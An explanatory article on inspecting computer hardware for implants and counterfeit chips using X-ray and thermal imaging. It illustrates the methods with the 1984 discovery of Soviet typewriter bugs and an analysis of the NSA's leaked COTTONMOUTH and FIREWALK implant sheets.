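# Inspecting hardware before installation: X-ray and thermal imaging in the search for implants and counterfeit chips

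## What inspectors look for and how X-rays and heat reveal it

Hardware inspection before installation means examining computers, network equipment and their parts between delivery and first use, to find changes made on the way from the designer to the buyer. Intel's white paper *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) covers such attacks over the whole life of a chip, including the stages before first use. Software alone cannot establish whether a machine is genuine, because it runs on the hardware being checked, so inspectors examine the hardware itself. X-rays pass through plastic and silicon and show the metal inside, and an infrared camera records where a running device gets warm. If the owner can spare a few samples, a laboratory can also strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its circuit.

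### A server board from the outside in

The main board of a server is a sheet of glass fibre and resin, roughly 30 to 45 cm on a side and 2 or 3 mm thick. Connectors for network cables, USB plugs, power and add-in cards sit mostly along its edges. They measure about 1 to 10 cm, and their metal contacts are about a millimetre apart. The sheet contains a dozen or more layers of copper foil, each a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and etched into tracks about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

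The components sit on the board's surface. The smallest resistors are 0.4 mm long. A chip's package is the housing that protects it and connects it to the board, and a large processor's package can be more than 7 cm across. Pins or solder balls join the package to the board, and the balls are often about half a millimetre wide. The package contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Dies range from under a millimetre to about 26 by 33 mm, the largest area that a standard lithography machine prints in one exposure. Many large processors combine several dies in one package, called a multi-chip module. Wires about 0.02 mm thick, or rows of tiny solder bumps, connect the die to its package.

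The last step inwards, to the die, brings the largest change in scale. The narrowest wires on a new processor's die are 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so a track on the board is at least five thousand times wider. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) review more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and put the features that an attacker must manipulate on a board at a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip.

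### Implants, counterfeits and Trojans

An implant is a device that somebody secretly adds to equipment to spy on it, control it or sabotage it. It can be a chip on a circuit board, a part between the board's layers, or a circuit inside a cable's plug. Researchers often call implants "board-level Trojans", as in *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020).

A counterfeit chip is one that a seller misrepresents, usually for profit. It may be a worn part from scrap, a cheap part labeled as a better one, an unlicensed copy, a factory reject, or a package with no die inside. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit inside a die. Many Trojans lie dormant until a rare condition chosen by the attacker triggers them, so ordinary testing tends to miss them.

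An attacker can implant a second die inside a genuine chip's package and leave the original circuit alone. Slides in Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeat rough prices for this from the hardware engineer Bunnie Huang: low tens of thousands of dollars for an implant connected by fine wires inside the package, and several hundred thousand for one in a wafer-level package, which is hardly larger than the die itself. According to the slides, the trade in counterfeit chips lowers these prices because it requires the same equipment and skills.

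Who could tamper with a chip depends on the stage of production. A chip starts as code at a design house, which usually licenses ready-made blocks from other firms and uses commercial software to turn the code into a layout. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) lists the vendor of a licensed block, the design house and the design software as possible sources of tampering at this stage. It cites a precedent from ordinary programming, in which a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's development tool, infected thousands of iOS apps.

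A foundry then prints the layout on silicon. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) lists empty patches in the layout as places where a malicious foundry could fit a Trojan. The foundry need not alter every chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a factory making a batch of at least a hundred chips for bank login cards, where an insider uses a separate mask (the stencil for one layer of the circuit) to alter a small subset. Standard tests on the batch would probably miss the altered chips. The same paper rates Trojans added at this stage as much harder to find than those added during design, which careful analysis of the design files can expose.

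After fabrication, a packaging firm seals the die and could enclose a second one with it. Distributors and brokers then resell the chips, which gives counterfeiters a chance to introduce fakes. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, link the growth of counterfeiting to a supply chain that draws parts from a widening mix of suppliers. Board makers and assemblers can then add or swap components, a risk that Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, blame on two decades of outsourcing. Finally, anyone who holds the crate for a few days on its way to the buyer can open it, alter the equipment and send it on, a practice known as interdiction. The dies are finished by then, so an interdictor will in practice add or replace parts rather than modify the silicon.

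Some threats are much more likely than others. Margin Research considers cheap counterfeits and electronic waste the most likely to turn up in a product. Board tampering takes a soldering iron and some skill, while Harrison and colleagues point out that chip tampering requires costly machines and an understanding of a circuit that may hold more than a billion transistors. They report that many security designers therefore include chip tampering in their threat models only for critical systems that a state might attack.

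Harrison and colleagues also argue that designers should first secure the communication between chips, with inspection filling the gaps. If two chips encrypt and authenticate everything they send each other, an implant on the wire between them cannot read the messages or change them unnoticed, however small it is and wherever it hides. Inspection is still needed because power regulators, push-buttons and simple logic cannot run cryptography, some attacks aim only to disable the machine, and a buyer of finished equipment has no say in how its designers protected it.

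### How X-rays tell materials apart

An X-ray image records how much of a beam gets through an object. In a laboratory tube, a hot filament releases electrons, a high voltage drives them into a metal target (typically tungsten), and about 1% of their energy comes out as X-rays. The object absorbs or scatters part of the beam, and a detector behind it measures the rest. For a single material and a single photon energy the attenuation law is

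$$I = I_0\, e^{-\mu x}$$

where $I_0$ is the intensity going in, $I$ the intensity coming out, $x$ the thickness, and $\mu$ the linear attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and on the photon energy. Where the beam crosses several materials, the products $\mu x$ add up. As Asadi (2019), in *X-ray Tomography*, a set of lecture slides, explains, an image needs partial absorption, so that something reaches the detector, and also different absorption in different parts, since otherwise there is no contrast.

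Reference tables list $\mu$ divided by density, so multiplying by density gives $\mu$. The comparison below uses half a millimetre of each material and photons of 80 keV (thousand electronvolts), which is within the range of common industrial tubes. Tin stands in for solder because modern lead-free solder is nearly all tin. The coefficients come from a 1969 compilation by NIST, the American standards institute, published under its earlier name. Copper's density comes from the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)*.

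| Material | Coefficient ÷ density (cm²/g) | Density (g/cm³) | $\mu$ (per cm) | Share of the beam through 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.207 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Copper | 0.718 | 8.96 | 6.4 | 72% |
| Tin (solder) | 2.90 | 7.29 | 21 | 35% |

Using the newer tables in *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996) would change these percentages by a point or two but not their order. Solder balls appear dark, copper appears grey, and the silicon die is nearly invisible. Much of the difference comes from the photoelectric effect, in which an atom completely absorbs a photon. The effect increases steeply with the number of protons in the nucleus, and tin has 50, copper 29, and silicon 14.

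At the thicknesses actually used, a single 0.035 mm layer of copper foil lets 98% of the X-rays through, the same as half a millimetre of silicon. An inspector looking for an extra chip will therefore mostly see its solder joints, metal frame and wires, and must pick them out from a dozen overlapping layers of tracks.

Wires inside the die absorb too few X-rays to show up easily. A copper wire 100 nanometres thick removes about 0.006% of an 80 keV beam. Photons arrive at random, so a count of $N$ fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$, and the detector would need some 240 million photons in every pixel just for the wire's shadow to equal the noise. Ptychography, which computes an image from overlapping diffraction patterns, is one way around this.

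Tubes also emit photons of mixed energies, and the part filters out the weaker ones first. The beam leaving a thick part is "harder", with a larger share of high-energy photons than the beam that entered, so the simple law no longer holds exactly. According to *Correction of beam hardening in X-ray radiograms* (2018), a pixel's grey level depends on the tube's spectrum and the detector's sensitivity as well as on the object, and most users know neither curve for their own machine. A given shade of grey therefore does not identify a material. Two images from the same machine at the same settings are still comparable, and inspectors rely heavily on such comparisons.

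Three kinds of X-ray image recur in the cases. Radiography produces a flat image in which everything along the beam overlaps. Computed tomography (CT) uses a computer to build a three-dimensional image from views at many angles. The image is made up of small cubes, or voxels, each with its own attenuation value. Laminography produces a similar image of a flat object, such as a board, by rotating it about a tilted axis so that the beam never has to cross its full width.

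The sharpness of an X-ray image depends partly on the size of the spot where electrons hit the target, since a wide spot blurs the edges of shadows. A small spot can withstand only a little power. Asadi's examples run from 25 watts on a spot of 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) down to 2 watts on one of 0.9 micrometres. Lower power produces fewer photons, so finer detail requires longer exposures.

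### Why a working device gives off heat

Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the current loses energy in the resistance it flows through. The chip uses roughly $\alpha C V^2 f$ of power this way, where $C is the total capacitance, $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle. Current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off. Almost all of this energy becomes heat rather than light or radio waves, so a chip that draws ten watts gives off about ten watts of heat. Thermography, or imaging with an infrared camera, shows which parts of the chip are giving off that heat.

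An implant also gives off heat when it draws power, so inspectors look for a warm spot where the design has no component, or a familiar chip with an unfamiliar heat pattern. The extra heat can be hard to detect. An implant that draws 50 milliwatts beside a 300-watt processor adds one part in six thousand to the heat, and copper layers and heat sinks spread the heat from both. Lock-in thermography can recover some of this faint signal by switching the power on and off and looking for temperature changes that follow the same rhythm. An unpowered implant produces no heat for thermal imaging to detect.

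### The reference unit and its weakness

A server board can hold thousands of components, and an extra one can look like any other in an X-ray or thermal image. Nearly every method therefore compares the suspect unit with a reference, usually called the "golden" sample, which is a unit or design file that the inspector believes to be genuine. Harrison and colleagues found datasheets a weak alternative for physical inspection because they seldom specify surface texture or markings closely enough to check against, and the permitted tolerances on a package's height, width and pins vary a lot.

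A reference is hard to obtain because someone must either know the system well enough to model it or own a sample they have reason to trust. Even then, the comparison has to detect tampering while ignoring ordinary differences between untampered units. If a manufacturer changes capacitor suppliers halfway through a production run, for example, the comparison will show a mismatch even though nobody has tampered with the boards. Harrison and colleagues add that hardly anyone has measured how subtle a realistic board attack can be or how much untampered boards vary, and that most researchers test their detectors on their own examples. A high detection rate on such examples is weak evidence that a detector would catch a capable opponent's tampering.

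If the reference carries the same change as the suspect, the comparison shows no difference and the inspector passes both. A Trojan added at the design stage is in every chip of that type, so comparing the chips with one another cannot expose it. Comparing a chip with the design file can reveal only changes made after the file was created. If the design software planted the Trojan, the two match. In the case of the foundry insider with the separate mask, most chips in the batch are clean and would serve well as references, but the inspector can catch the change only if an altered chip happens to be among those examined.

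Without a reference, an inspector can compare units bought at different times from different sellers, guessing that an attacker did not reach all of them. This works against interdiction, which targets particular shipments, but not against anything introduced at the source. The inspector can instead account for every part on the board by its function, but this is slow and hardly practical for a die with billions of transistors.

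### The scale of each threat

An image can show a feature only if its pixels are a few times smaller than the feature. Imaging a board 30 cm square with 0.05 mm pixels takes 36 million pixels, about as many as a good camera has. Imaging one layer of a die 2 cm square with 10-nanometre pixels takes four trillion. The table gives typical sizes, and its last column lists the methods that can resolve them.

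| Threat | What the inspector has to see | Feature size | Methods within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant on the surface of a board | An extra or exchanged part | 0.4 mm to several cm | Eye, camera, radiography |
| Implant in a plug or between board layers | A small chip, its joints and wires | 0.02 to 1 mm | Radiography, CT, laminography |
| Implant as a second die in a package | The die's outline and its wires | about 0.02 mm | High-resolution radiography, CT |
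| Counterfeit chip, relabelled, recycled or empty | Surface marks, wrong or missing die, wrong wires | 0.02 to 1 mm | Optical microscope, radiography, CT |
| Counterfeit chip with a cloned die | Differences in the circuit's layout | 10 nanometres to a few micrometres | Microscopy of the opened chip |
| Hardware Trojan in an older chip | Added or altered transistors and wires | 100 nanometres to 1 micrometre | Electron microscope after delayering, ptychography |
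| Hardware Trojan in a new processor | The same | 10 to 50 nanometres | Electron microscope after delayering; ptychography for the larger features |

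## Soviet implants in American typewriters, found by X-ray in 1984

In July 1984, a technician at the US National Security Agency (NSA) X-rayed a typewriter from the American embassy in Moscow and found a Soviet implant inside it. For about eight years, implants of this kind had been picking up what embassy staff typed. The agency called the search Project GUNMAN. Sharon Maneki, an NSA historian, described it in *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), drawing on internal reports from the mid-1980s and on interviews, many of them recorded more than twenty years later. Because the agency was describing one of its own successes, its account is probably more reliable on what the engineers found than on who deserves the credit. An older internal NSA history of the Cold War, since declassified, differs from Maneki's account on several points.

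### The tip and the swap

In August 1983 the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, learned that an allied country had found an implant in equipment at one of its embassies. Maneki does not name the country. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a technical reconstruction of the case, names France and puts the device in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy, relying on a 2015 Russian news article.

NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that only a large, modern industry could have made its parts, so the Soviets had probably built more than one. Someone without technical training could install it quickly. Only an exceptionally well-trained searcher was likely to find it by taking the equipment apart and looking. The agency therefore decided to bring the embassy's equipment home, where it could examine everything thoroughly and out of Soviet sight. President Reagan approved the plan in February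 1984. Walter Deeley, the head of communications security, gave his staff 100 days to replace the embassy's teleprinters, printers, computers, cipher machines and copiers.

The embassy had no central inventory, and its equipment often did not match the diagrams. According to the internal NSA history, the typewriters were an afterthought, and the official in charge would have shipped everything else without them. It reports that a hurried count found about 250 typewriters, but IBM's factory could spare only 50 replacements, which went to the most sensitive offices. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2024) says the team replaced every typewriter in the building, but 50 replacements were too few for that.

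About 10 tons of equipment went into the embassy and 11 tons came out. Staff carried most of it up and down the stairs because the Soviets switched off the lift after the first day. The ambassador told his employees that they were getting an upgrade.

### Recording and sealing the new equipment

The replacements also had to reach Moscow unaltered, so the NSA inspected them before they left. For two months, its staff passed the equipment through four trailers on the agency's grounds. In the first, they tested whether each item worked. In the second, they X-rayed every item, took it apart and recorded any oddities in a library of standards. Maneki says only that staff performed "special procedures" in the third. The fourth was for storage.

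The library was meant to let inspectors compare a machine returned from Moscow for a periodic check with the record made of it before it travelled. Because each machine served as its own reference unit, ordinary differences between units did not affect the comparison.

The seals came in layers:

- A coating on the components would show if anyone disturbed them.
- The equipment travelled in plastic bags that the agency believed nobody in the Soviet Union could copy.
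- Burlap around the crates marked them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs officers could not inspect. The staples in the burlap and the seals on the straps carried microscopic markings.
- Light sensors in the shipping trailers recorded the dates on which anyone opened the door.

Two couriers accompanied the shipment to Germany, where American guards watched it in a warehouse until it could fly on to Moscow. At the embassy, an NSA employee installed attic alarms wired to alert the Marine guards. The agency found no sign of tampering with shipments in either direction. The Soviets may never have tried, or they may have tried and left no trace, though the second seems unlikely with so many independent seals.

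Seals also depend on recipients handling them properly. In the spring of 1984 an NSA chemist visited a naval ship and asked to see how it stored its cipher keys, which came in a tamper-proof canister inside a plastic bag. The custodian said the bags were good for keeping fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of the canister at once, which removed the protection. The agency later set up a branch to train its customers. In 1988 the State Department built a permanent facility to inspect and package all its overseas-bound equipment for handling unencrypted text.

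### Ten thousand sheets of film

About 25 people searched the old equipment at Fort Meade, the agency's headquarters in Maryland. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard for that model. Their main X-ray machine was a portable unit about 30 to 40 cm long. They pointed it down at the item, which lay on a sheet of film. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found an implant.

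The inspectors started with the cipher machines, where most of them expected to find implants, but found nothing for two months. Michael Arneson, the technician who eventually found one, had thought typewriters were a more likely place, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis's review of a book on the affair, *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019). He took a typewriter apart to see where an implant could fit, so that he could take fewer and clearer X-ray images of those places.

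On the evening of Monday 23 July 1984, Arneson noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric. He then X-rayed the whole machine, and the images of the keyboard showed a mass of circuits. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether this was an implant, because some newer typewriters had a memory and therefore extra electronics. The location persuaded them that it was, because the circuits sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, an odd place for a manufacturer to put a memory.

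By then film was running short. In a 2006 interview, one analyst recalled that the team had used 10,000 sheets, while Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. His figure, which is best treated as approximate, works out to roughly one sheet per kilogram of equipment returned from Moscow, although some of the film may have been used on the replacements. Boing Boing's *Ingenious Cold War keylogger the Russians used to bug Selectric typewriters* (2019) quotes a magazine article that mentions "tens of thousands" of X-rays. The same analyst had urged colleagues to take fewer. In NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, the originally classified version of the study, he is glad that "Mike ignored my advice" and X-rayed the entire machine.

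Of the 44 typewriters in the first lot, six contained implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to inspect machines in the field, and the search found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, for a total of 16. The internal NSA history gives a figure of ten for the first lot but the same total. When the story became public in March 1985, CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) reported "about a dozen".

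By Maneki's count, more than half of the Moscow implants were in typewriters that the first swap had not replaced. The agency had put its 50 replacement typewriters in the most sensitive offices, which was reasonable, but an office's sensitivity was a poor guide to where the implants were. According to the internal history, one of the most productive implants was in the agricultural attaché's office.

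### How the implant read the keys

A Selectric prints with a metal-coated ball that carries all its characters in four rows. Pressing a key tilts and turns the ball until the right character faces the paper. Six small metal latches control the movement, and each key moves its own combination of them. Crypto Museum works through the code for the Selectric II. Two latches choose one of the four rows. The other four choose the rotation $r$, in steps from the ball's central position:

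$$r = 5 - a - 2b - 2c - 5d$$

Each letter on the right is 1 if its latch moves and 0 if it doesn't. The combinations in use give every whole number from −5 to 5, which makes 11 positions in each of four rows, or 44 characters. The shift key turns the ball half a circle to reach the other 44.

Anyone who knows which latches moved therefore knows which key the typist pressed. The Soviets replaced the six latches with copies in non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced the bar beside the latches with a hollow one that held the electronics. Six magnetic sensors inside the bar detected the magnets' movement.

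The implant stored each character as a four-bit code and, once it held eight, sent them by radio in a short burst. It could not detect the space bar, backspace, tab or shift, or the hyphen, which moves none of the six latches. Four bits allow only 16 codes, but the implant could sense 43 different keys, so on average nearly three keys had to share a code. NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could probably recover the text from the likelihood of different letters. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the rarer ones shared.

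Some versions ran on eight to ten batteries inside the bar. Others drew mains power, in some cases through an altered switch, which was the oddity Arneson saw. A skilled technician could fit the whole implant in about half an hour. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely did this while Soviet customs had the typewriters, which would make it a case of interdiction. The embassy was supposed to send machines for classified work by courier, but a few travelled with ordinary office furniture. According to the internal NSA history, the KGB, the Soviet security service, could easily have picked these out because they had special modifications to stop them leaking radio signals.

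The bar looked like a single piece of metal to the naked eye. But it was aluminium, which absorbs X-rays about as weakly as silicon does, so the denser parts inside showed up on film. The COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK implants in a later NSA catalogue also hide electronics in a part that the equipment needs anyway.

### Why earlier searches missed it

American security teams had swept the embassy for years, partly with equipment from the 1950s. Their spectrum analysers, which display radio signals by frequency, were too slow to register the implants' short bursts. The Soviets also set the transmitters close to the frequencies of local television stations, whose stronger signals hid the bursts. They could switch the implants off remotely when a team arrived. The teams also used detectors that send out a radio signal and pick up the harmonics, or multiples of its frequency, that electronic parts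 return even without power, but the implants filtered these out.

Two clues preceded the discovery. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney, but nobody knew what it was for. It was sized for two of the three frequency bands that the implants used. The Soviets also barred their own staff from typing secrets on electric typewriters, and sent manual ones to their embassies only in diplomatic pouches.

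A technician X-rayed the embassy's typewriters in 1978. He assumed any implant would draw on the machine's power supply, so he took images only of the motor, the switch and the motor's start capacitor. The delivery dates, from NSA reports of October 1984, show what he could have found. The numbers for Leningrad are those given by Crypto Museum.

| Delivered | Place | Implants | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
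| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Batteries |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Batteries |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

Maneki explains the failure by saying that the implants of 1978 ran on batteries and left the power parts unchanged. This is true of three of the four implants then in Moscow, but the fourth, which had arrived in November 1977, used mains power. The technician may not have X-rayed that machine, or it may have been one of those without an altered switch.

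Film and a portable X-ray source would have been enough to find the implant in 1978. Its batteries were mercury cells, and mercury absorbs X-rays even more strongly than tin, so a single image of the bar should have shown a row of them. The technician had no reason to X-ray the bar, because before 1984 American officials believed that the Soviets eavesdropped on the embassy only with microphones.

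The NSA had an allied warning that the Soviets were putting implants inside office equipment, which justified continuing the search through two months of finding nothing. The search was also limited to the contents of one embassy, most of which the agency had in its own trailers. Examiners used known standards to see what each model should look like. Because 38 typewriters in the first lot were clean, engineers could later take apart a bugged machine and a normal one side by side.

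Arneson found the first implant by noticing a coil in the switch, one of the parts that the technician had checked in 1978. He credited luck, and said he could easily have missed the coil after so many days of looking at X-rays. By 1984, ten of the thirteen implants in Moscow ran on mains power. If the Soviets had kept to batteries, the switch would have looked normal, and somebody would have had to use scarce film to X-ray the keyboard without any sign that it held an implant.

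## COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK in the NSA's catalogue

In August 2008, NSA engineers were offering their colleagues FIREWALK, a network socket with a hidden radio. Their internal catalogue also listed three USB implants named COTTONMOUTH. The catalogue came from ANT, a division that supplied equipment to Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that broke into foreign computers and networks. ANT stands for either Advanced Network Technology or Access Network Technology, and Crypto Museum's *NSA*, an overview of the division, uses both. Most products in the catalogue have a one-page sheet with a description, a price and a delivery status.

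### The leak and the date of the sheets

*Shopping for Spy Gear*, by Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, revealed the catalogue in the German magazine Der Spiegel on 29 December 2013. The magazine published 49 pages of the catalogue. The next day Jacob Appelbaum, an American security researcher and activist, presented some of the devices at a hacker conference in Hamburg. The NSA declined to comment.

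The article named no source for the catalogue, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze soon pointed out, but many readers assumed it came from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked most of the NSA documents in that year's news. According to Techdirt's *Are Other NSA Employees Leaking Documents Under The Cover Of Snowden?* (2014), Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who held Snowden's files, hinted strongly that it came from somebody else. Schneier (2014), in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, attributed it to a second leaker, who he guessed was either an NSA employee or contractor in Germany or a German intelligence officer with access to NSA documents. The journalist James Bamford also argued for a second leaker in August 2016, having searched Snowden's archive and found no reference to the catalogue (Fortune, 2016). The leaker is still unknown and the evidence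 for a second one is indirect, but Greenwald, Schneier and Bamford all knew Snowden's files at first hand.

Because the source is anonymous, the sheets could also be forgeries, and Blaze warned that hoaxers might exploit credulous reporters. The best evidence that they are genuine came in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released code for attacking firewalls, with code names that match those in the catalogue. The firewall sheets are therefore very probably real, and the others probably are too, but this does not prove that anyone built the sockets.

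The classification stamp at the foot of the sheets contains the date 8 January 2007, which is the date of the NSA's manual on how to classify documents. The date follows the words "Derived From: NSA/CSSM 1-52", where 1-52 is the manual's number, and the NSA's current *Policy Manual 1-52* replaced an edition with that date. Some websites date the sheets themselves to January 2007, and Crypto Museum's *FIREWALK* gives 8 January 2007 for the sheets on FIREWALK and its components. In The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, the same stamp appears on a staff newsletter article, even though the article looks ahead to a deadline in November 2005.

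The COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK sheets are dated 08/05/08 near the top. This means 5 August 2008, since other sheets have dates such as 06/24/08, with the month first. The American Civil Liberties Union, which hosts a copy, also dates the document to 2008 in *NSA's Spy Catalogue* (2013), though the latest sheets are from April 2009.

### Three USB implants and a network socket

COTTONMOUTH-I is an implant inside a standard flat USB plug. According to the NSA's sheet, it contains a small computer called TRINITY, a radio called HOWLERMONKEY, some switches and a USB hub, which lets one port serve several devices. The hub presumably lets a keyboard keep working through the plug while the implant communicates with the computer as a second device. One version, MOCCASIN, comes permanently attached to a keyboard. ANT could also make one with an unmodified USB connector at the other end. Operators can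 use the implant to load attack software onto the computer and then exchange data with that software, and can reprogram the implant after installation.

COTTONMOUTH-II goes inside the computer. Its hub and switches sit inside a pair of stacked USB sockets, a common arrangement at the back of a main board. Wires connect them to the same digital hardware as in COTTONMOUTH-I and to a "long haul relay", a longer-range radio that the installer conceals elsewhere in the case. According to the sheet, the system needs further integration before deployment.

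COTTONMOUTH-III fits the computer, hub, switches and short-range radio into one taller socket with a network port and two USB ports. It can communicate by radio with other COTTONMOUTH devices nearby or with a relay in the same case. The sheet describes only USB functions, so the network port seems to be there because the original part has one.

FIREWALK is hidden in the same kind of stacked socket but attacks the network port. It copies traffic at up to a gigabit (a billion bits) per second, filters it and sends the selected part out by radio. It can also inject packets, the small blocks in which networks carry data. These functions give NSA operators a tunnel into the network, much as if they had plugged in a computer behind the firewall. The COTTONMOUTH devices work with STRAITBIZARRE, an NSA program that runs on the target computer. FIREWALK's sheet mentions no such program, so a search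 of the computer's disk would probably find nothing.

| Product | Form | Quoted price | Price per unit | Status on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug | $1,015,000 for 50 | $20,300 | Available January 2009 |
| COTTONMOUTH-II | Stacked USB socket with a separate relay | $200,000 for 50 | $4,000 | Available September 2008 |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Stacked network and USB socket | $1,248,000 for 50 | $24,960 | Available May 2009 |
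| FIREWALK | Stacked network and USB socket | $537,000 for 50 | $10,740 | Prototype available August 2008 |
| TRINITY | Computing module | $625,000 for 100 | $6,250 | Special order, vendor selected |
| HOWLERMONKEY | Radio board | $750 each for 40, or $1,000 each for 25 | $750 to $1,000 | Available, delivery in three months |

COTTONMOUTH-II looks cheap at $4,000 because that price can hardly include everything on the sheet. A TRINITY module alone cost $6,250, so the $4,000 probably covered only the socket and its wiring. Schneier's *COTTONMOUTH-II* (2014), a widely read transcription, mistakenly repeats COTTONMOUTH-I's price and date.

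The COTTONMOUTH-I and FIREWALK sheets do not show that the NSA deployed either device. In August 2008, COTTONMOUTH-I was five months from its planned availability and FIREWALK was a prototype. Crypto Museum goes further than the sheet, writing that the agency "was able to manipulate" the socket, probably in the supply chain or at the factory.

The catalogue contains better evidence that other added hardware was used. The sheet for GINSU, a program that restores deleted NSA software, lists it as released and deployed in June 2008. GINSU works only on computers with BULLDOZER, an implant that sits on the connector for add-in cards and that the agency installed by interdiction. If that status is accurate, the NSA had put BULLDOZER into at least some computers by then.

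### The computer and the radio inside

TRINITY is a multi-chip module, which takes up less space than separate packages. It combines a 180 MHz processor, 4 megabytes of flash memory for its programs, 96 megabytes of working memory and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuit the user can reconfigure by loading a file. The working memory consists of three chips, so the module has at least six dies. The FPGA lets the same hardware handle USB signals in one product and network signals in another.

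FIREWALK's sheet lists only the HOWLERMONKEY radio. Crypto Museum's reconstruction adds a TRINITY module. FIREWALK's price of $10,740 is consistent with that, since TRINITY and the radio together cost about $7,000.

Both TRINITY and the cheaper MAESTRO-II replaced designs based on an older microcontroller. The catalogue lists a successor, JUNIORMINT, with a processor more than twice as fast and dies attached face down to save more space. ANT planned to have the smallest version of JUNIORMINT ready by June 2010. An inspector who used the 2008 sheets to estimate the size of a current implant would therefore probably look for something too large.

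The HOWLERMONKEY sheet shows four boards, shaped to suit different hiding places. They range from a narrow strip 51 mm long to the FIREWALK version, which is 16 mm square and about as wide as a network socket. ANT built the radio from commercial parts because, according to the sheets for two other devices in the catalogue, nobody can trace such parts to the NSA. An inspector who found one of these implants would see chips anyone could buy and would learn little about who put them there.

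### Crossing an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. It stops an attacker who can work only over the internet, but an implant can provide its own connection.

COTTONMOUTH-I starts working when somebody plugs in the altered keyboard or cable. The implant loads software onto the computer, and the software sends stolen data back to the implant through a hidden channel in the USB traffic. HOWLERMONKEY then transmits the data to a second device within range, which could be a listening post or another implant on a machine with an internet connection. From there the data travels over ordinary networks to the NSA's Remote Operations Center, and commands return by the same route. If the listening post is too far away, other implants can relay the signal.

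ANT described the radio as short to medium range and gave no power or frequency. In the comments on Schneier's *HOWLERMONKEY* (2014), two readers tried to estimate its power. Clive Robinson saw no provision for cooling in the photographs and guessed a few milliwatts or less, with a range in the low tens of metres. Iain Moffat pointed to a commercial chip that transmits 10 milliwatts at up to 600 kilobits per second.

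At 600 kilobits per second, sending one second of traffic from a busy gigabit line would take nearly 28 minutes. FIREWALK therefore had to filter the traffic, and would have been better suited to picking out passwords or selected messages than to copying everything on the network.

A steel server case also blocks much of a radio signal. A socket at the back of the machine sits in an opening in the case, so it is a better place for a transmitter than most other spots on the board.

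### An ordinary socket beside a FIREWALK socket

Nobody has publicly shown a captured FIREWALK, so any description of how one would appear to an inspector is inferred from the catalogue sheets, Crypto Museum's drawing (which the site labels an artist's impression) and how ordinary sockets are built.

One stacked socket, with a network port above two USB ports, is about 17 mm wide, 28 mm high and 25 mm deep. Small transformers behind the network port isolate the computer from the cable. They are made of copper wire wound on rings of ferrite (a magnetic ceramic). The socket also contains two indicator lights and a few resistors and capacitors. Some models include the chip that converts between the signals on the cable and the computer's data.

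The FIREWALK version would add the radio board, the computing module and probably two of those network chips. Gigabit Ethernet sends data in both directions at once over the same four pairs of wires, so a simple tap would pick up the two signals mixed together. The easiest solution is to use one network chip to end the connection from the cable and another to start a new connection to the computer. The USB ports already bring five volts into the socket, so supplying power would be no problem.

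The Register (2013), reporting on Appelbaum's talk, described FIREWALK as looking no different from a standard network socket. That should be true from the front, but the back might be deeper, since Crypto Museum's drawing places two extra circuit boards there. The solder joints are a better clue. In a comment under Schneier's *FIREWALK* (2014), the security researcher Nicholas Weaver noted that somebody would have to unsolder the original socket and solder in the replacement. This can leave flux residue, or joints that look different from their neighbours. Robinson replied that an attacker could prepare a complete board in advance and swap it during the interdiction. The inspector would then have to look for a serial number that did not match the factory's records.

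A board 16 mm square and 1 mm thick weighs about half a gram, and the module and other chips might bring the whole addition to 2 grams. That would be easy to measure on a loose socket, but a server board weighs a kilogram or more, and ordinary differences in solder and components could easily hide 2 grams. The attacker could also trim some plastic or metal to compensate. Weighing works better when the addition is large. In a comment under Schneier's *TRINITY* (2014), Robinson recalled that investigators had once weighed payment terminals bound for a British supermarket, because some contained hidden mobile-phone modules and opening a terminal would have ruined it.

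A flat X-ray image should be enough to tell the two sockets apart if the inspector has a clean one for comparison. If the shell is a copper alloy a quarter of a millimetre thick, the beam crosses two walls, or half a millimetre in total, and about 72% of it gets through at 80 keV. A solder ball half a millimetre thick would let through about 35% of what remains, so roughly 25% of the beam would get through where there is a ball, compared with 72% beside it. The six dies would be nearly invisible, but the regular grid of solder balls under the module should stand out because ordinary transformers and contacts have no similar pattern.

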